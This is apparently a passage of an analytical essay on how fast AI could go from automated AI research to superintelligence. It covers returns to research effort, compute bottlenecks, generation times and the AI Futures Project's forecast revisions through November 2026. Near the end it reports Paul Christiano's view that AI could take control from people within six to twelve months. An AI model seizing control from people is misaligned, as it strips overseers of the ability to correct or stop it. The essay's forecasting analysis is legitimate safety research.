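Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. GATE's equation for software has the same form, with β in place of φ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of improvement. λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could improve software by the same percentage every year. With a higher β, that percentage falls over time.

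While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, doubling A doubles E. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives a growth rate of

(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Above 1, progress accelerates without any new hardware, which is a software intelligence explosion. At exactly 1, software keeps improving by the same percentage each year. Below 1, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly.

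Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent doubling time of training efficiency. Nine doublings therefore take

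4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then the software is 512 times better than at the start, and progress is about 11 times as fast. At ten times the original pace, progress that takes a year today takes about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on the 76%. The table shows how it changes if every doubling takes the same time, or if each takes 20% longer than the last. It also shows the effect of needing four more doublings.

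| Length of each doubling | r, if β is 1.01 | Nine doublings | Thirteen doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% shorter than the last | 1.39 | 17 months | 18 months |
| Same as the last | 1 | 40.5 months | 58.5 months |
| 20% longer than the last | 0.74 | 94 months | 218 months |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate fully automated AI research from superintelligence. The number hardly matters if r is 1.39, because the last four doublings together take about a month, but they take more than ten years if r is 0.74. A forecaster who is confident that r is well above 1 can therefore be confident that the gap is short without knowing how many doublings it takes, at least until software approaches its limits.

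The 17 months could also be too long, because the calculation starts at today's pace. A developer that automated its research would probably get an immediate speed-up from having far more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. If automation immediately made progress five times faster, the same nine doublings would take about three and a half months.

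### Where do the estimates of r come from?

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, for three areas of AI. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025). *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the number of published papers in each area as a stand-in for research effort and compares its growth with the growth of software efficiency.

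Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals ran from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The other two include 0.74, the value of r at which 17 months became nearly eight years in the table.

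The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's budget. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models roughly tripled. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, r comes out slightly below 1.

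The estimates of r could be too low or too high. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r. But Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and that some software improvements, including the Transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from buying more chips, in which case r would be lower once hardware stops growing.

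Another problem is that Ho and Whitfill's data measure how efficiently developers can train an AI. The feedback law fits best when A instead measures how efficiently an AI runs, because doubling that efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. To use the data, Chan and colleagues have to assume that training a better AI is equivalent to having proportionally more researchers. That assumption could be too pessimistic, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one excellent one.

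The value of λ also looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by about 2.6, although duplicated work should make the gain smaller than twofold. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β alone. But the length of each doubling depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone doesn't determine the timing. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. Progress then accelerates less, reaching under six times its original pace after nine doublings, but those doublings take only four months longer (21 instead of 17).

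Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a simulation to combine uncertainty about r, the initial speed-up, and how much better software can get. Their central value for r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

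The limit on software is the most speculative part of that forecast. To estimate it, the researchers interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and asked them to guess the size of each gain. In the comments on the article, one of the researchers agreed that the simulation should have used a much wider range, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The 20% is therefore probably too low if the rest of the model is right.

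### Can AI researchers do without more computing power?

An AI company needs chips to test its researchers' ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers may spend their time waiting for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill use a common formula in which research effort equals K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. The exponent 2/3 is their estimate of computing power's share of research spending. Under this formula, if K is fixed, eight times as many researchers produce only twice the effort. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 3, rather than above 1, and none of the central estimates of r is close to 3.

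With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, this change makes each doubling take about 46% longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than 23 years instead of 17 months. The increase comes from one assumption about how labour and computing power combine. The longer figure isn't a realistic forecast, because it assumes no initial speed-up and no new chips for two decades.

The formula still puts no limit on how much extra labour can help, but there is a ceiling if ρ, the substitution parameter from Davidson's takeoff model, is negative. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. When labour and computing power have equal weight, the ceiling on effort is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 for ρ = −0.2 but only 4 for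 ρ = −0.5. A ceiling of 32 would still allow a very short gap if ideas didn't get much harder to find, but a ceiling of 4 probably wouldn't.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, that suggests each can replace the other. The paper measures this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually holds back progress.

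Their basic model gave σ = 2.58, which would allow an explosion if r is above 1. They then supposed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation got cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

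The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio changed.

The main reply is that researchers can often predict the results of large training runs from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. This one-off gain helps at first but doesn't remove the ceiling in Whitfill and Wu's model. To get past it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments or find improvements that need no experiments.

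Defenders of a software explosion can also point out that the amount of computing power per researcher has already changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either computing power or researchers stopping progress. This is decent evidence against a very low ceiling on acceleration, though it is weaker if progress depends on the number of large experiments.

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also want more tests of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Such tests would be more informative than another statistical study of the same few companies, but only those who can afford a very large training run can check the results at full scale.

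### What if some tasks still need people?

The feedback law assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do 5% of it at their old pace, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 20. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration will sustain itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI ability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent figure is about 9% and rising.

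The limit on the speedup rises from 20-fold to 100-fold when people's share of the work falls from 5% to 1%, so a fixed limit is misleading if that share keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

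In Tadepalli's model, AI can become more efficient or learn new tasks, and the slower of these two kinds of progress determines whether research accelerates in the long run. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, research has to wait for the people who do the rest. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips over more work, so each task gets less computing power.

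Each kind has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by the 0.86 growth rate of research staff and gets an r of 1.07. These rates are continuously compounded, equivalent to growth of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before. Software progress alone would then cut the share of work left to people by more than two-thirds a year. After adjusting for how much the remaining tasks hold back the others, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

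Both central estimates are above 1, but an explosion happened in only 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of them and capability in 85%. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, and uncertainty about efficiency growth mattered more than all other inputs combined.

Estimates of growth in software efficiency differ by a factor of ten. The price of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for better hardware. Another estimate in Tadepalli's data, which covers only software improvements that help equally at every scale of computation, is 0.09 a year. Dividing 0.09 by 0.86 gives a return of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. That return is probably too pessimistic, because the estimate leaves out most of the software progress between 2012 and 2023. The result therefore depends heavily on which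 improvements are counted as efficiency.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which is perhaps the most serious obstacle. It also never reaches full automation, and it excludes explosions that come from AI choosing research directions better than any human. Some of these omissions raise the estimate and others lower it, so the true chance could be well above or below half.

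In response to the problem of remaining tasks, Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion despite bottlenecks. They concede that there is little evidence about which tasks will stay difficult. Even an explosion in AI research might not produce superintelligence quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad abilities from the narrow ones that help with AI research. AI could improve quickly at making algorithms more efficient but much more slowly at work such as biology, where feedback comes from slow experiments.

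### Training time and the vertical asymptote

Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, every doubling after the second takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If each doubling needed its own training run of at least three months, all nine doublings would take about 29 months. If the minimum were one month, they would take about 18 months.

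Developers may be able to shorten training runs. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms could make both training runs and experiments progressively faster. If a developer needs only a tenth of the computation to reach the same ability, it can finish in roughly a tenth of the time on the same chips. It could instead keep the three-month run and train a much better model. Developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

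With r at 1.39, the feedback law implies that an endless series of doublings would finish after about 19 months, when A becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, each round takes time, because an AI has to finish helping to build a better one before the better one can start work.

Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four in a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so A can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all fit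 into two years, but if they lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total would grow without limit.

Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first four improve the software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year it is 1,024 times better. The average doubling time falls from three months in the first generation to about three weeks in the fourth. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would approach zero, but A would be finite on every date. In the continuous feedback law, by contrast, any r above 1 produces an asymptote. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that the cost of checking new systems may rise.

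Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, but these changes would probably soon stop helping unless the model itself improved. Ord suggests that progress would accelerate while automation shortened each generation, continue as fast exponential growth once generations couldn't get any shorter, and then level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

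Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An infinite METR time horizon, as in Lifland's accelerating trend, would mean only that AI never failed at the kinds of tasks METR tests. The AI could still lack creativity or need far more data than a person to learn something new.

Ord's result implies that an explosion is harder to recognise from early data. In the simple feedback law, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. In a more general model, a few months of accelerating progress don't show whether the acceleration will continue, because that depends on how returns and generation times change later. Ord therefore wants AI companies to report their generation times.

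The result is less reassuring about the gap to superintelligence, because superintelligence requires only a finite improvement. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year. But the time each generation takes sets a minimum gap. If superintelligence is four generations away and each takes at least three months, the gap is at least a year, however high r is. If one very good generation is enough, the minimum is three months.

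## How does the AI Futures Project forecast the gap from automated coding to superintelligence?

Forecasting the gap requires estimating how good AI will be at research when people stop doing it, how quickly it will improve after that, and how far it has to go. The AI Futures Project has done this twice, with quite different methods. Its first forecast, published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, put the median gap from the superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence (ASI) at about one year. A new model replaced it in December 2025 and gave a longer gap. The project's forecast dates have moved much further than its gap, most of all in November 2026.

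### Human years divided by a speed-up

The 2025 forecast split the gap into three steps. It placed a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and ASI. A SIAR beats a leading company's best researcher by twice as much as that person beats the company's median researcher.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long the company's human researchers would need with no help from AI and no new chips, and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the step. AI 2027 gives these medians:

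| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero instead | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

In the first step, the 15% covers the possibility that the first SC already has all the skills of a SAR. Otherwise, the median is four years of human work. The speed-up grows exponentially as the work gets done, so when a share s of it is complete, research goes 5 × 5^s times as fast as humans alone could manage. The calendar time is

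4 × ∫₀¹ ds / (5 × 5^s) = 4 × (1 − 1/5) / (5 × ln 5) ≈ 0.4 years,

or a little under five months. A constant speed-up of 5 would have given nearly ten months. The simulation's median for the step is 0.3 years rather than 0.4 because it includes the cases with no wait at all.

If SC arrives in March 2027, the three steps together give a median ASI date of April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. The upper end is so late because the forecast holds computing power fixed, so more computing power can't sustain progress if new ideas run out. For the last step, the 80% range for the time humans alone would need extends to a million years, which the forecasters thought was probably too high.

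### Where the numbers came from

The forecasters based the four years for the first step on guesses about what an SC might lack. It might need only new training environments, which would take people about two years to build, or about five if training in them took much more computing power. Or it might need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data. They thought that would take years but not decades, because game-playing AI had overcome similar obstacles within about a decade.

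The speed-up of 5 reflects a company that can write code about 100 times faster but still has to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. For a SAR, the forecasters tried three methods, which gave speed-ups of 417, 26 and 24. They thought 417 was too high and settled on 25, noting that the other two methods had "surprisingly converged". This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods multiply by the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which came from a survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

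The next speed-up comes from the same survey, whose median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the research taste of its best one instead of its median one. A SIAR is two such jumps beyond a SAR, and 3.25² is about 10, so the speed-up rises from 25 to 250. This assumes that better research taste keeps speeding up progress at the same rate far above the best human. The forecasters argue that ability shows no sign of levelling off among the best researchers, so it would be a coincidence if the limit lay just above them.

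The human-only times for the later steps are very sensitive to the earlier guesses. Suppose building an automated median researcher took ten years' worth of research, and getting from there to a SAR took another five, so that the total grew by a factor of 1.5. The step from a SAR to a SIAR is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes another 19 years. If the step from median researcher to SAR took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years, more than three times as long.

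Forecasters from FutureSearch expected the first step to take nearly twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and the second about three times as long. The human-only times assume that a company has a superhuman coder but doesn't use it, which has never happened. Lifland later told AXRP that these times were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

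### Research taste and the December 2025 model

The newer model simulates the path from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages, with computing power growing along the way. The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with the Automated Coder (AC). In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

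The model separates taste from coding because a shortage of chips for experiments limits how much extra coding helps. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour speeds up software research only about 15-fold in the model. Taste raises the value of each experiment, so an AI with twice the taste gets twice as much from the same chips. The project therefore expects taste to drive any very fast takeoff.

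AI with better taste improves software, which in turn leads to AI with even better taste. To test whether this loop can accelerate by itself, the project imagines that AI does all the research while its coding ability and computing power stay fixed. It then compares how long successive doublings of AI's uplift take, where b is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which the project calls a taste-only singularity.

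Two quantities determine b. Suppose that software ten times as efficient brings enough taste to multiply research effort by 10^M, and that making software ten times as efficient requires 10^N times as much accumulated research. M/N is then the return to research effort, r. Each doubling of effort requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but researchers do it at twice the pace, so

b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

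In the median case, M is 0.248 and N is 0.315, so r is about 0.79 and b is about 1.2, which means each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The inputs are very uncertain, though, and b is below 1 in 38% of the simulation's runs.

The AI 2027 forecast implied a b of about 0.7, and only 17% of the new model's runs have a b that low. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months with a b of 0.7 and 45 months with a b of 1.2. The 45-month figure overstates how long takeoff lasts in the new model. Growth in computing power and further progress in coding also speed up takeoff, and b doesn't include them, so a run with a b above 1 can still reach ASI fairly quickly.

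According to the AI Futures Project, most of the change in b came from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The project had derived the old estimate from the guess about how long people would need to get from SC to SAR. It based the new one on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability at other tasks. This evidence is better but indirect, since AI might improve more slowly at judging experiments than it did at tasks that are easier to score.

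The focus on taste also sets the project apart from Davidson, who mainly measures how much less computation new software needs to match old software. AI 2027 argued that this misses part of the progress, because the old software might need far more computation to match the new, or might never match it. Its example was the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. The argument is sound, but forecasters have decent data on efficiency and hardly any on taste. Lifland told AXRP that nobody had publicly studied how fast taste improves as AI becomes more capable, although he considers it the most important number for a fast takeoff.

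### From the model's output to a forecast

Lifland doesn't take the model's results as his forecast. The table shows the model's probabilities for the gap from AC to ASI under his settings, and the probabilities he settled on in December 2025.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

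He expected a faster takeoff than the model predicts for two main reasons. First, the model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to pay off than better software, but he thinks they might matter within a year. Second, companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. The first reason explains why most of the added probability falls between one and three years. Even if taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, extra chips may still lead to ASI within that time.

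Lifland adjusted his date for AC in the opposite direction, from the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He thinks such mistakes probably make the model's takeoff too fast as well, but that the missing hardware progress matters more. This is reasonable, but it means much of the probability he puts on a gap of one to three years comes from his judgement about something outside the model.

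His later median of two years for this gap fits the table. He told AXRP that his 80th percentile was about ten years or a bit more. He gives slow takeoffs less attention. He said they are sometimes harder to analyse and feel less urgent because people could respond to them later.

Kokotajlo, who trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates, made a similar adjustment towards faster takeoffs. One weak point is the last part of the gap. The model simulates how good AI becomes at AI research, but ASI has to be better than people at virtually everything, and the project calls its conversion between the two very rough.

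### Revisions from April to August 2026

The April 2026 revision was almost entirely about coding. METR's newer measurements showed AI's time horizon growing faster, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that AC might only require AI that can do coding tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, these and smaller changes led both forecasters to adopt earlier AC dates. The only change to the takeoff forecast was a small adjustment to Kokotajlo's settings that made takeoff slightly faster.

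Relying on time horizons made the AI Futures Model's date for AC very sensitive to a single setting, which controls whether the growth of time horizons speeds up. In February, when METR published its own simpler model, it pointed out that changing this setting could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR suspected that uplift would give a much tighter estimate. METR's model treats coding and taste as one skill, so it wasn't an alternative forecast of takeoff.

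In August the project made coding uplift its preferred way to forecast the date of AC. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in the spring of 2028. Methods using time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates.

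Measurements of uplift vary widely, however. Anthropic's employees reported a typical uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in a study where they might have to work without it.

The August revision added time for retraining to the takeoff part of the model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste, suggested that taste was improving faster than Lifland had assumed. He raised his estimate of its rate of improvement by about a tenth. He also raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median researcher does, from 3.7 times to 4. Both of these increases speed up takeoff.

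Halstead introduced his random limits on the gap from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in the same revision, when he first published his own forecast. His upper limits halve the share of takeoffs that last more than five years, and his lower limit removes a quarter of those shorter than six months.

The AI Futures Project also settled on assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, its forecasters hadn't agreed on this. Their supplementary material implied that they allowed for slowdowns by governments, but some of them explicitly assumed there would be none. Differences between older and newer forecasts could therefore come partly from the change in assumption.

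### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, new evidence from inside an AI company made these forecasts outdated. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

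*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on things other than their work. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November.

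All the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by much. Their probabilities that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029.

Several rough methods support the new date. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a SAR in the second half of 2027. Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated points to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. None of these methods allows for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so all three dates could be too late. Employees could also be exaggerating the speedup, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

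The forecasters also kept only the AI Futures Model runs that matched an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those runs is February 2027. In a typical run, AI's research taste had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. Also requiring the runs to match an estimated acceleration of 1.2 in May makes the dates later, because a higher figure in May means AI's contribution has been growing more slowly.

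Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the error is only in the model's settings. Here it keeps only a small, extreme set of runs from a model whose forecast had just been far off. If the error is in the model's structure, the remaining runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

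### How far the dates and the gap have moved

The table compares the project's main forecasts since April 2025. The dates are medians for SC in the first row and for AC in the next two.

| Forecast | Lifland's date | Kokotajlo's date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | About 1 year from SC to ASI |
| December 2025 | Mid-2032 | Late 2029 | About 2 years from AC to ASI (Lifland) |
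| April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 | Little changed |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later, which is why the April 2025 dates are later than the scenario's. A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so the November forecast implies that AC will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too.

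Lifland's date moved about two years later, then two years earlier, then at least another two and a half years earlier. The gap changed much less, growing by about one year. But that increase doubled the gap, which matters a great deal to anyone planning to use that time.

The doubling is partly due to the definitions, since AC is easier to reach than SC. The one-year figure also assumed that SC would arrive in March 2027, and the newer model tends to link early arrival with fast takeoff. A fairer comparison uses the gap from SC to ASI in both models. The old forecast gave a 50% chance that this gap would be no longer than about a year, and the new model gives 38%. The project became less confident in a fast takeoff, but by less than the two medians suggest.

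Most of that change came from better modelling, but the two large shifts in 2026 came from observing AI. A simpler calculation gives a gap between the two medians. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that if events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The November forecast doesn't necessarily imply a much shorter gap. When Lifland and colleagues published it, 2028 was less than 14 months away. If AC was still to come, TED-AI could arrive before 2028 only if the gap between them was shorter than that. A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 must give at least a 65% chance to a gap of less than 14 months. But Lifland's earlier median for the gap was 15 months, so he already gave a gap under 14 months a probability not far below 50%. A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 35% chance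 of arriving before 2028 could have changed their forecast date for AC by years without changing their forecast of the gap.

### Disagreement from outside the project

Some people outside the assessment team read METR's findings as evidence of a very short gap. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take control from people within six to twelve months. Christiano was known for arguing that takeoff would be slow. Mowshowitz also reports that many people remain sceptical.

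In a comment on *Q1 2026 timelines update*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said his forecasts for AC and TED-AI were close to Lifland's, but slightly earlier for AC and later for TED-AI. This suggests that he expected a longer takeoff than Lifland did, although the difference between median dates isn't the same as the median gap. He said his views weren't very stable, and they may have changed since, because he wrote before the METR assessment.

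The most direct challenge to the November forecast concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings on how far AI is speeding up AI research, but argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that forecasters are reading too much into them. People who expect a long gap often accept that AI will automate AI research, but argue that it will then have to wait for data from fields where it can't generate its own, so evidence of faster AI research gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a delay plausible but isn't sure of it, and also suspects that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing power for experiments.

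The first objection is strong because it concerns the part of the model that the project itself calls very rough. In the model, a SAR that keeps getting better at AI research becomes a TED-AI more or less automatically. AI 2027 defended a similar assumption by arguing that an AI extremely good at research would carry many of its skills over to other fields, especially if its training aimed at general skills. That may be true of work such as planning or writing, where an AI can practise and check its results on a computer. The argument is less convincing for medicine or engineering, where it may have to wait months to find out whether an idea worked. Better evidence would come from checking whether the AIs that have improved most at AI research have also improved in those fields.

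## Does an earlier first milestone mean a shorter gap?

If new evidence convinces a forecaster that the first milestone will arrive several years earlier than expected, they still have to decide whether to shorten their forecast of the gap that follows. One argument for shortening it is that whatever brings the first milestone early, such as AI that improves quickly for a given amount of effort, will also bring the next one soon afterwards. An opposing argument is that developers will have far more computing power if the first milestone arrives late, so the gap should be shorter in that case.

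### The same causes at work twice

Lifland told AXRP that if coding automation arrived within a year, that would suggest it hadn't needed much training computation or algorithmic progress. The steps from there to superintelligence would then probably need less of both. Halstead applied the same reasoning in the other direction in the AI Futures Project's August update, where he took early signs of human-level research taste as evidence that human-level coding was also nearer than he had thought.

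Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives two more specific reasons. One is that the distance between the milestones can't exceed the distance from present AI to the later milestone. Davidson thought that AI trained with 10²⁷ operations, using 2020 algorithms, could still do less than 20% of cognitive tasks. If training AI that can do all of them takes 10³⁶ operations, his median estimate, the two milestones could be up to nine orders of magnitude apart, but if it takes 10³¹, they can be at most four apart.

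Davidson's other reason is that developers can increase the compute in their largest training run fastest while that run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. When he wrote the report, that share had room to grow by three or four orders of magnitude, but he expected only one or two to remain by 2030. In his model the share triples every year, so three orders of magnitude allow more than six years of this growth, and one allows only about two. A gap that starts later therefore includes less of this growth.

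Lifland also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow a lot in the 2030s if AI hasn't automated much of the research by then, because companies can't keep multiplying them at recent rates. The same increase in effective compute would then take longer. The AI Futures Project added, in reply to a reader, that slower growth spreads the uncertainty over more years, so a forecast that moves later may also become less certain.

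### Computing power that piles up

Kokotajlo has doubts about this link, although his own group's model contains it. "I'm not sure that's correct", he wrote in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then and the first methods to reach the milestone will probably use it inefficiently. If the first automated coder needed an enormous data centre, AI researchers might find many easy ways to reduce the computing power it needs.

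A rough calculation with Davidson's figures shows how large the effect could be. Davidson assumes that running one human-level AI takes about 10¹⁶ operations a second. Suppose training lasts 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, and the same chips then run copies of the AI. The number of copies they can run at once is the number of operations used in training divided by 10²³.

| Operations needed for training | Copies the same chips could run |
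|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion |
| 10³¹ | 100 million |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 |

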